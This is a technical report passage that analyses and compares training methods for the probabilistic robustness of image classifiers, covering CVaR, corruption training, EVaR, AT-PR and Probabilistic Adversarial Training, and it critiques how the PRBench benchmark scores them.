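CVaR at ρ = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · E[max(ℓ − α, 0)] }

For the ten losses, α = 0.5 gives 0.5 + (1.5 + 3.5)/(0.2 · 10) = 3.0, while α = 0.1 gives 3.2 and α = 4 gives 4.0. Any α between 0.5 and 2.0 gives the minimum, 3.0, because exactly a fraction ρ of the losses lies above α.

Robey and colleagues mix two conventions in their formulas. The subscript on their CVaR is the fraction of perturbations left out, so they would write the CVaR above with 0.8 instead of 0.2. In the same passage they equate the ρ-essential supremum with a quantile counted from the bottom, which would give 0.1 in the example instead of 0.5. In this report, ρ always means the worst fraction of perturbations.

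### The training algorithm

The algorithm of Robey and colleagues alternates between adjusting α and adjusting the network. For each batch of training images, it keeps a separate threshold α for every image and does the following:

1. Draw M perturbations of the image from Q and compute their losses.
2. Compute the slope of the CVaR formula with respect to α, which is 1 − (number of losses at or above α)/(ρM).
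3. Subtract the slope, multiplied by a step size, from α.
4. Repeat these three steps T times, with fresh perturbations each time.
5. Hold α fixed and move the network's weights one step in the direction that reduces (1/(ρM)) · Σ max(ℓ − α, 0), averaged over the batch.

If too many losses lie above the threshold, the slope is negative and α rises. If too few do, α falls. With the ten losses above, ρ = 0.2, a step size of 1 and a start at α = 0, the first slope is 1 − 10/2 = −4, so α jumps to 4. It then falls to 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, where two losses are at or above it and the slope is zero. (The example reuses the same ten draws at every step.)

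Only draws with losses above α affect the network in step 5, and each has weight 1/(ρM). The search for α is a convex problem for any network, unlike the search for the worst perturbation in adversarial training. Step 5 is still ordinary, non-convex network training.

Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and a step size of 1.0 for α throughout. They tried values of M from 1 to 20 and found that more draws gave more robust networks. They chose T from the same range and found that using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they trained a ResNet-18 for 115 epochs (passes through the training data).

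With M = 20 and T = 10, each update computes 200 losses and up to 20 gradients per image. Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack computes 11 losses and 11 gradients. Robey and colleagues describe their method as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training, but the counts at these settings don't support that. In the PRBench experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per epoch for CVaR training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for ordinary training.

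The step size of 1.0 causes trouble when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.01 and M = 20, each loss at or above α adds 5 to the update to α. If α starts at 0, the first step raises it to 99 and each later step lowers it by only 1. After ten steps α is 90, far above any loss, so the network learns nothing from the batch. The published algorithm gives no starting value for α, but starting at 1 would lead to much the same result. This may be the instability that Robey and colleagues suspected at small values of ρ.

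Sorting the losses avoids the problem. If ρM is a whole number, setting α to the (ρM + 1)-th largest loss minimises the CVaR formula exactly for that sample, with no step size to choose. In the example this is the third-largest loss, 0.5. Both bad draws then contribute to the update, whereas at α = 2.0 the draw with a loss of exactly 2.0 contributes nothing.

### What M draws can represent

No choice of α can make up for a sample that contains none of the worst perturbations. On average, ρM of the M draws come from the worst fraction ρ. With M = 20 and ρ = 0.01, 82% of samples contain none of them.

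When ρM is 1 or less, the CVaR of the sample is its largest loss. With an exact threshold and 20 draws, training at ρ = 0.05, 0.01 or 0.0001 therefore always means training on the worst draw. On average, about 5% of the perturbation distribution has a higher loss than that draw.

Small samples also give CVaR estimates that are too low on average. Suppose the ten losses in the table are the whole distribution, each with probability one tenth. The true CVaR at ρ = 0.2 is 3.0. If the learner draws only two perturbations at a time, the sample CVaR averages 1.22, because 64% of the pairs contain neither of the two worst losses.

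A sample needs M = 1,000 draws to include, on average, ten from the worst 1%. At a tolerance of one in a million, the same average requires ten million draws per image at each update, which rules out training directly at such tolerances.

Training with 20 draws per image in each epoch can still help at ρ = 0.01. Over 115 epochs the network trains on 2,300 perturbations of each image, of which about 23 come from the worst 1%. Tolerances of 0.05 and 0.01 also require similar margins. With a flat boundary and noise in an ℓ₂ ball, a CIFAR-10 image must be at least 3.0% of ε from the boundary to meet the looser tolerance and 4.2% to meet the stricter one. A network that comfortably meets the first may well meet the second.

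### Training on one random perturbation

Corruption training is the simplest of the alternatives. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth add one random perturbation to each training image and then train as usual. This minimises the average loss over perturbations, which is the CVaR at ρ = 1. PRBench draws this noise uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball by default. Robey and colleagues trace training on noisy inputs back to 1992.

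This training takes as long as ordinary training, 3 seconds per epoch in the PRBench timings. Zhao reports that Wang, Webb and Rainforth show, in theory and in experiments, that the robustness gained on training images carries over well to test images.

Drawing one noisy copy of each image per epoch rarely finds rare failures. An image with a failing fraction of 0.01 produces a failing copy about once in 100 epochs and has a 31% chance of producing none in 115. Most updates therefore come from noisy copies that the network already labels correctly. This hardly matters for a failing fraction of 0.2, because the network mislabels about one copy in five.

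Corruption training and CVaR training need only samples from Q and the network's training gradients, so they work as easily with simulated rain or recorded camera noise as with perturbations drawn from a ball. Methods that search for bad perturbations by following the gradient back to the pixels can't use a noise source that they can only sample.

### Entropic value at risk

*PRASS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the CVaR with the entropic value at risk (EVaR), for settings in which perturbations arise by chance and not from an attacker. The definition is

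EVaR at ρ = min over t > 0 of { ( ln E[e^(tℓ)] + ln(1/ρ) ) / t }

EVaR comes from the Chernoff bound, which uses the average of a random quantity's exponential to limit how often the quantity can be large. For any t, the loss exceeds the expression in braces on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations. EVaR is the minimum of this expression over t, so it is another upper bound on the quantile. It is at least the CVaR and at most the largest loss. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.2, it is 3.55, reached at t ≈ 1.2.

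Both measures equal the worst average loss an opponent can produce by reweighting the draws. For the CVaR, the opponent can multiply the weight of any draw by at most 1/ρ, so the worst case here puts half of the weight on each of the two worst draws. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) uses this interpretation to train on the CVaR, and notes that Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR in 2012 by changing which reweightings are allowed. For EVaR, the limit is on the total change in the weights, so the opponent can put about 85% of the weight on the draw with loss 4.0, 8% on the one with loss 2.0 and the rest on the other eight.

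Every draw contributes to the EVaR gradient, so there is no hard threshold that can end up far above all the losses. An older method, tilted training, uses the same exponential average with a fixed t. Robey and colleagues object that t has no clear relation to robustness and that training becomes unstable when t is large. The first objection doesn't apply to EVaR, because the minimisation derives t from ρ. The second still does, since the best t grows without limit as ρM approaches 1. When ρM is below 1, the EVaR of a sample is again its largest loss. EVaR reweights the draws, but it can't account for failures too rare to appear among them.

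### Training on the widest failing region

AT-PR, short for adversarial training for probabilistic robustness, searches for failures with an attack instead of waiting for random noise to hit them. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. Zhao argues that a learner who wants a low failing fraction should look for the widest failing region instead, and poses this problem for each image:

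largest k such that, for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, every point within k of x + δ fails

The network then trains on x + δ, the centre of the largest ball in which it misclassifies every point. Correcting this point should also correct many of its neighbours.

A one-dimensional perturbation set shows how ordinary adversarial training and AT-PR differ. Let δ range from −1 to 1, and suppose the classifier fails between 0.30 and 0.34, with a loss of up to 6, and between −0.9 and −0.5, with a loss of up to 2. The failing fraction is 0.22. Ordinary adversarial training picks the narrow region, and correcting it lowers the failing fraction to 0.20. AT-PR picks δ = −0.7, where k = 0.2, and correcting that region lowers the failing fraction to 0.02.

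Zhao notes that the problem can't be solved exactly in practice. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that runs PGD from several starting points to collect failing examples. It then explores the decision boundary around each one to estimate how far the failures extend, and trains on the example with the largest estimate. This makes it the slowest method in the PRBench timings for a ResNet-18, at 160 seconds per epoch. The formula doesn't define a training example for an image with no failing perturbation, so an implementation needs a separate rule for such images.

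The one-dimensional example favors the method because the widest region there is also the most probable one. In many dimensions, the widest region may not be the most probable. For example, the ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image could contain two failing regions, a slab and a cube. The slab restricts a single pixel value to a tenth of its range and leaves the others free. It holds 10% of all perturbations, but the largest ball inside it has a radius of only 0.1ε. The cube is half as wide as the perturbation ball. Its radius is 0.5ε, so AT-PR would choose it, although it holds only about one perturbation in 10⁹²⁵. Huang and colleagues made the same point about radius and volume when they defined their version of the requirement.

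Whether trained networks have failing regions of such different shapes is an empirical question. AT-PR also has no setting for ρ. It is designed to lower the failing fraction, without prioritizing images whose fraction is just above ρ over those whose fraction is far below it.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir start from two probability distributions over images. The first, p_dis, favours images u that are close to the training image x, and the second, p_vic, favours images that the classifier labels badly:

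p_dis(u) ∝ e^(−c₁‖u − x‖²) and p_vic(u) ∝ e^(c₂ℓ(u))

Both p_dis and p_vic cover the whole range of pixel values, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Multiplying the two gives a distribution that assigns higher probability to adversarial examples, which are images close to x that the classifier gets wrong. Training should push p_dis and p_vic apart, so that few images have high probability under both.

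They measure this separation with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If perturbations come from p_dis, their lower bound on the probability of a correct answer is

1 − p(x) ≥ 1 − ( ln Z − H − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ) / γ

where Z is the constant that makes p_vic sum to one, H is the entropy of p_dis, and γ is the smallest value of c₂ℓ at any failing point.

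The bound is simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence cancels ln Z and H, and leaves c₂ times the average loss under p_dis. At a failing point the loss is at least ln 2, so γ is at least c₂ ln 2 and the bound implies

p(x) ≤ E[ℓ] / ln 2

This bound is Markov's inequality applied to the loss. It is weak, because guaranteeing a failing fraction of 0.01 requires an average loss below 0.007. For the ten losses above, it gives a limit of 1.04, which is useless because a fraction cannot exceed 1. Corruption training with Gaussian noise already minimises the average loss under that noise, which is the quantity in the bound.

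The learner draws its samples in a new way. It takes adversarial examples from the product of the two distributions, rather than adding plain noise, and weights each one by e^(−c₂ℓ) to cancel the bias toward high losses. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under p_dis as the number of samples per image grows. In principle, this reaches the goal of corruption training more efficiently, because rare failures appear more often in the samples.

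The practical algorithm departs from this theory to save computation. It draws one adversarial example per image and normalises the weights over a batch of 256 different images. Correct weights would then need an extra factor for each image, the average of e^(c₂ℓ) over its noisy copies, which takes too much computation. If the factor were left out and c₂ kept at 0.42, an image with a loss of 10 would get only 1.5% of the weight of an image with no loss, so the hardest images would have little effect on training. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace c₂ in the weights with a much smaller number, β = 0.001.

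With β this small, an image with a loss of 10 has 99% of the weight of an image with no loss, so the penalty that Zhang and colleagues describe for extreme adversarial examples is only about 1%. They report that removing the weights lowers average probabilistic robustness by up to about three percentage points. Such a small reweighting seems unlikely to have that effect, and they give only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated runs.

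An appendix works out what the algorithm minimises with large batches. For each image it is the entropic risk

R = (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λℓ)], with λ = c₂ − β = 0.419

and the average over images gives slightly less weight to those with high losses nearby. This is the objective of tilted training with t = 0.419. For the ten losses R is 1.15, between the mean of 0.72 and the CVaR of 3.0. At β = c₂ the objective for each image would be the average loss, and at β = 0 it would be unweighted adversarial training on the sampled examples. The chosen β is 0.24% of the way from the second to the first. The lower bound on robustness still holds with R in place of the average loss, but it is looser.

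A larger gap is in the sampling, which is assumed to be exact in the analysis. The algorithm uses Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise and which Tit and colleagues used to estimate small failing fractions. It starts from a random image and takes 100 steps that increase the loss while pulling the image back towards x. For a step size of 0.3, the standard recipe adds noise with a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.3), or 0.77, at every step, but Zhang and colleagues use 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is much closer to an ordinary attack, which follows gradients to find a nearby image with a high loss, than to random sampling.

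Exact sampling would not be an improvement at these settings. With c₁ = 0.3, the density of p_dis for a single pixel falls by only 26% from one end of the pixel range to the other, so a true sample would look like random noise rather than a slightly altered photograph. The theorem would then bound the error on images that nobody expects the classifier to label. The sampler's low noise keeps the training examples close to the original images.

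A developer cannot set ε or ρ directly in this method. The constants c₁ and c₂ only control how far the adversarial examples lie from the image, so the developer has to tune them, measure ProbAcc(ρ) at the required radius and repeat. Each attempt is slow, because a full run of 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes nearly 12 hours on one RTX 5090 graphics card, or about seven minutes per epoch.

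## How the training methods compare when measured alike

In 2022, Robey and colleagues reported that their CVaR training gave more probabilistic robustness than adversarial training. PRBench, a 2025 benchmark of training methods, ranks adversarial training higher. Most of the conflict comes from which test images the two papers count, but the ranking also changes with perturbation size.

### The 2022 comparison

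Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with uniform noise of radius 8/255. All figures are percentages of the full test set.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average probabilistic robustness | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Corruption | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| PGD attacks | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
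| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training had the highest ProbAcc, but only PGD training left the network much resistance to an attack.

Robey and colleagues slightly overstate their result. They write that their method beats every baseline by more than six points at ρ = 0.01, but its lead over the closest baseline, a variant of adversarial training called DALE that scores 82.90%, is 5.65 points. They also write that the lead grows as the tolerance gets stricter, which is true against ordinary training (from 5.1 points at ρ = 0.1 to 9.4 at ρ = 0.01) but not against PGD training, where the lead shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.2.

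On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, CVaR training reaches a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.54%, only slightly higher than the 98.34% for PGD training. Under attack, the CVaR-trained network's accuracy is 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for the PGD-trained network, so adversarial training is clearly the better choice in this setting.

The corruption row is odd because the network trained on random noise did no better on random noise than the network trained without it. Either corruption training is useless at this radius or the baseline was weak, and PRBench's results favour the second explanation.

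### What PRBench counts

For PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets, using ten network designs and 13 training methods. They trained at a radius of 8/255, except on MNIST, and drew 100 perturbations per test image to measure ProbAcc. They conclude that adversarial training usually beats the methods designed for probabilistic robustness, and they describe probabilistic robustness as coming "for free" with adversarial training.

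The table gives PRBench's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.01. KL-PGD is PRBench's own variant of adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities most. ALP also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The "all images" column was calculated for this report by multiplying the two columns before it, and is not in PRBench.

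| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) as published | ProbAcc(0.01) over all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Corruption | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD attacks | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 46.34 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 44.77 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 44.01 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 97.85 | 72.4 | 48.41 |

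The published ProbAcc covers only the images that a network labels correctly without noise. Of the 10,000 test images, the PGD-trained network labels 8,383 correctly, and about 8,216 of those meet the tolerance. The corruption-trained network labels 9,417 correctly, and about 8,937 of those meet it. The corruption-trained network therefore meets the tolerance on about 700 more images, although its published score is three points lower.

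Each network is therefore scored only on the images it classifies correctly, and this set differs between networks. An image that a network barely gets right tends to fail under noise and lower the score, while an image that it gets wrong is left out. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and a perfect ProbAcc at every tolerance. Zhang and colleagues write that more than 97% of test samples are at least 99% robust after adversarial training. For PGD training, this is true of 98% of the images the network classifies correctly and 82% of the whole test set.

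The conversion assumes that if a network mislabels an image without noise, it also mislabels more than a fraction rho of the nearby inputs. Any exceptions would raise the true ProbAcc, so the products are lower bounds. They are probably close to the true values, because Bungert and colleagues found few exceptions in a CVaR-trained network. For PGD training, the product is 82.2%, close to the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues measured directly.

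Dividing each ProbAcc(0.01) in Robey and colleagues' 2022 table by the method's clean accuracy gives about 97.6% for PGD adversarial training, 94.4% for CVaR training and 83.9% for ordinary training. With PRBench's denominator, adversarial training would have ranked first in their comparison.

### The charge against the 2022 code

Zhang and colleagues regard it as a flaw that the 2022 code divides by the number of all images, including misclassified ones, and they removed the misclassified images in their own experiments. But the published formula compares every answer with the correct label, so an image that gets the same wrong label on every draw already fails.

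The published tables are consistent with this formula, since ProbAcc is below clean accuracy in every row for all three datasets. For example, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has a ProbAcc(0.1) of 83.18% and a clean accuracy of 84.38%. If the code had counted wrong answers as successes whenever they stayed the same across nearby inputs, this network's ProbAcc would have been far above its clean accuracy, because adversarial training makes wrong answers stable too.

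Zhang and colleagues also quote an earlier paper's statement that the robustness of a wrongly classified sample "should be 0". This supports the 2022 formula over removing the image, because an image scored as zero stays in the denominator.

PRBench's conditional figure becomes misleading when it ranks networks whose clean accuracies differ by 20 points.

### What the denominator does not explain

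Even when measured over all images, the methods that train on random draws score differently in the two papers. CVaR training scores 88.55% in the 2022 table but 83.2% in PRBench, where it falls below ordinary training. Corruption training scores 79.19% in the 2022 table but 89.4% in PRBench.

PRBench's CVaR network differs from the original, with a clean accuracy of 89.91%, four points lower. Its accuracy is 33.45% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.71% under PGD for the original, but zero under the C&W attack and AutoAttack. When a network resists one gradient attack and fails completely under another, training has usually made its gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the nearby inputs it misclassifies.

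The training tolerance ρ may account for some of this difference. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ in their algorithm raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy, the same direction as the difference here. PRBench lists 20 draws per image for CVaR training but gives no value of ρ. Until somebody tunes both methods under one protocol, the evidence doesn't show that CVaR training, which takes more computation, beats corruption training.

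### Larger perturbations

Adversarial training becomes the better method at larger radii. The next table shows average probabilistic robustness, again multiplied by clean accuracy, for the same ResNet-18 networks under uniform noise.

| Training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Corruption | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
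| CVaR | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD attacks | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

At 8/255, nearly all of the PGD-trained network's errors are on images it also misclassifies without noise. When the noise is nearly four times as large, it loses only four more points, while the corruption-trained network loses 27. The PGD-trained network overtakes the corruption-trained one at a noise size between 0.08 and 0.1.

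These products are also lower bounds, because noise turns some wrong answers into right ones. They are too low by at most the clean error, which is 5.8 points for corruption training. That isn't enough to close the 13-point gap at radius 0.12.

None of these networks trained at radius 0.12, so the last column measures how well robustness extends beyond the training radius. Someone who expects noise of that size would train on it, but the table has no such network. Another ResNet-18 in PRBench, trained on Gaussian noise, converts to 79.6% at radius 0.12, level with PGD training, which suggests that training on the expected noise would matter.

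Adversarial training's lead at radius 0.12 also depends on the network. At this radius, corruption training beats PGD training on four of PRBench's five transformers, all of which started from pretrained weights, and is less than half a point behind on the fifth. For the largest, ViT-Large, the converted averages are 89.1% for corruption training, 86.7% for ordinary training and 85.6% for PGD training.

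### Results for Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues test at a still larger radius of 0.2, or 51 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They compare their method, which trains on sampled adversarial examples, with several kinds of adversarial training. The table gives results for four of the ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. CLP, like ALP, penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs.

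| Training | Clean accuracy | Average robustness, radius 0.1 | Average robustness, radius 0.2 | Radius 0.2, over all images | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 82.00 | 95.26 | 77.03 | 63.2 | 45.80 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 95.25 | 78.22 | 62.8 | 40.58 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 95.37 | 78.77 | 65.6 | 44.11 |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44 | 95.53 | 80.62 | 66.5 | 32.53 |

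The average of 95.53% probably leaves out misclassified images, since clean accuracy is 82.44%, so the "all images" column converts these figures in the same way.

The new method ranks first at both radii. It leads CLP by 0.16 points at radius 0.1 and by 1.85 points at radius 0.2, but the lead at radius 0.2 is less than one point when all images are counted. Its accuracy under a PGD attack is 13 points lower than that of PGD training.

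In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, the network scores practically the same under attack without the loss weights (32.15%), so the method's lower accuracy must come from its sampled training examples, which have no fixed radius. Training on larger changes than PGD training uses would also explain why the method does best at large radii. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the weights, which play down extreme adversarial examples.

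The evidence for the weights is also mixed elsewhere. Adding them to PGD training raises the average at radius 0.2 from 58.99% to 62.21% for a wide network on CIFAR-100, but lowers it from 77.03% to 75.97% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Interpreting differences of this size requires repeated runs. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at radius 0.12, this paper reports averages of 92.80% for AT-PR and 92.55% for PGD training, while PRBench reports 95.46% and 94.85%. These gaps between the papers are larger than the new method's 0.4-point lead over CLP at that radius. The comparison also leaves out corruption training, the alternative that takes the least compute for someone who expects random noise.

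### Generalisation gaps and training time

A generalisation gap is the score on training images minus the score on test images. Zhang and colleagues report it in PRBench for average probabilistic robustness at 8/255:

| Training | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.24 |
| Corruption | 4.83 |
| CVaR | 3.90 |
| PGD attacks | 11.40 |
| KL-PGD | 7.28 |
| AT-PR | 11.69 |

The gap column appears to include misclassified images, which the robustness column leaves out. The PGD-trained network's published robustness score on test images is 99.63%, so adding its gap of 11.4 points would give an impossible training score of 111%. Its test average over all images is 83.5%, and adding the gap to that gives a believable training score of about 95%. If the gaps do include misclassified images, much of the PGD gap is a difference in clean accuracy between training and test images.

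With ordinary and corruption training, robustness to attacks is almost the same on training and test images, but only because the networks fail under attack on both.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the smaller gaps. They use algorithmic stability, which limits the generalisation gap by how much the trained network could change if one training example were replaced. Their bound for adversarial training contains a term proportional to

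4βε + 2L

where L and β limit how fast the network's outputs change with its weights and how fast the gradient changes with the input. They show that the CVaR objective avoids this term. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller gap, though, and this bound is loose. At ε = 0, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, but the term is still 2L instead of zero.

KL-PGD takes 27 seconds per epoch on the ResNet-18, slightly less than PGD training. Training time matters more for larger networks. On ViT-Large, an epoch takes 82 seconds with corruption training and 950 with PGD training, so 100 epochs take a little over two hours with corruption training and more than a day with PGD training.

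### Is probabilistic robustness free?

PGD training cuts the share of test images that are labelled correctly but miss the 1% tolerance from 9.7% to 1.7%. It also raises the share that the network gets wrong without noise from 5.2% to 16.2%. A developer who already needs resistance to attacks and has accepted that loss gets probabilistic robustness without giving up anything more. A developer who expects only random noise of radius 8/255 would lose 11 points of clean accuracy, train for ten times as long, and end up with a lower ProbAcc over all images.

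Corruption training leaves a ResNet-18 with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the method is unsuitable where an attacker can search for failures.

PRBench also has a composite score, which rescales each of seven measures so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, and adds them up. Adversarial training methods rank highest when every measure has equal weight. The rescaling exaggerates small differences. Among the ResNet-18 networks, ProbAcc(0.05) ranges only from 93.48% to 98.82%, while clean accuracy ranges from 73.98% to 94.85%, so one point of ProbAcc would count as much as about four points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights depend on the use, since resistance to attacks may matter most in a safety-critical system and clean accuracy may matter most in a consumer product.

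From these results they cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods specifically for probabilistic robustness. However, adversarial training still has trouble balancing robustness, generalisation and clean accuracy, while the methods designed for probabilistic robustness keep higher clean accuracy and smaller generalisation gaps. AT-PR, which combines the two approaches, takes a lot of computation.

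The hypothesis is reasonable for systems that face attackers. For random noise near the training radius, it is wrong by PRBench's own results, because the network that did best over all images was trained on plain random noise. Those results also give reason to doubt that more elaborate training is needed.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison tests all networks at the same radius and gives each method the chance to train at it. Otherwise the result depends on both the quality of the method and how far its robustness happens to extend. ProbAcc at 8/255 and average robustness at 0.12 favour different ResNet-18 networks, so the choice of network should be based on results at the radius that matches the expected noise.

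Noise with the same radius can differ greatly depending on its distribution. In PRBench, changing from uniform to Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.1 lowers the ordinary network's average from 61.65% to 44.2%, but lowers the PGD-trained network's average only from 96.59% to 94.5%.

The denominator of each score should be the full set of test images. To measure only how noise affects correct answers, testers can instead use the images that every network in the comparison labels correctly, so that no network raises its score by mislabeling hard images. If a score covers only the images that a network itself labels correctly, publishing clean accuracy beside it at least lets readers convert it to a score over all test images.

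Sampling only 100 perturbations per image favours networks that have many images with failure rates just above the tolerance. In PRBench, loosening ρ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the published ProbAcc of the corruption-trained network by 2.1 points and that of the PGD-trained network by 0.7. More draws would therefore probably reduce corruption training's seven-point lead by a point or two. Testing every network on the same perturbations would also prevent chance differences between samples from favouring one network.
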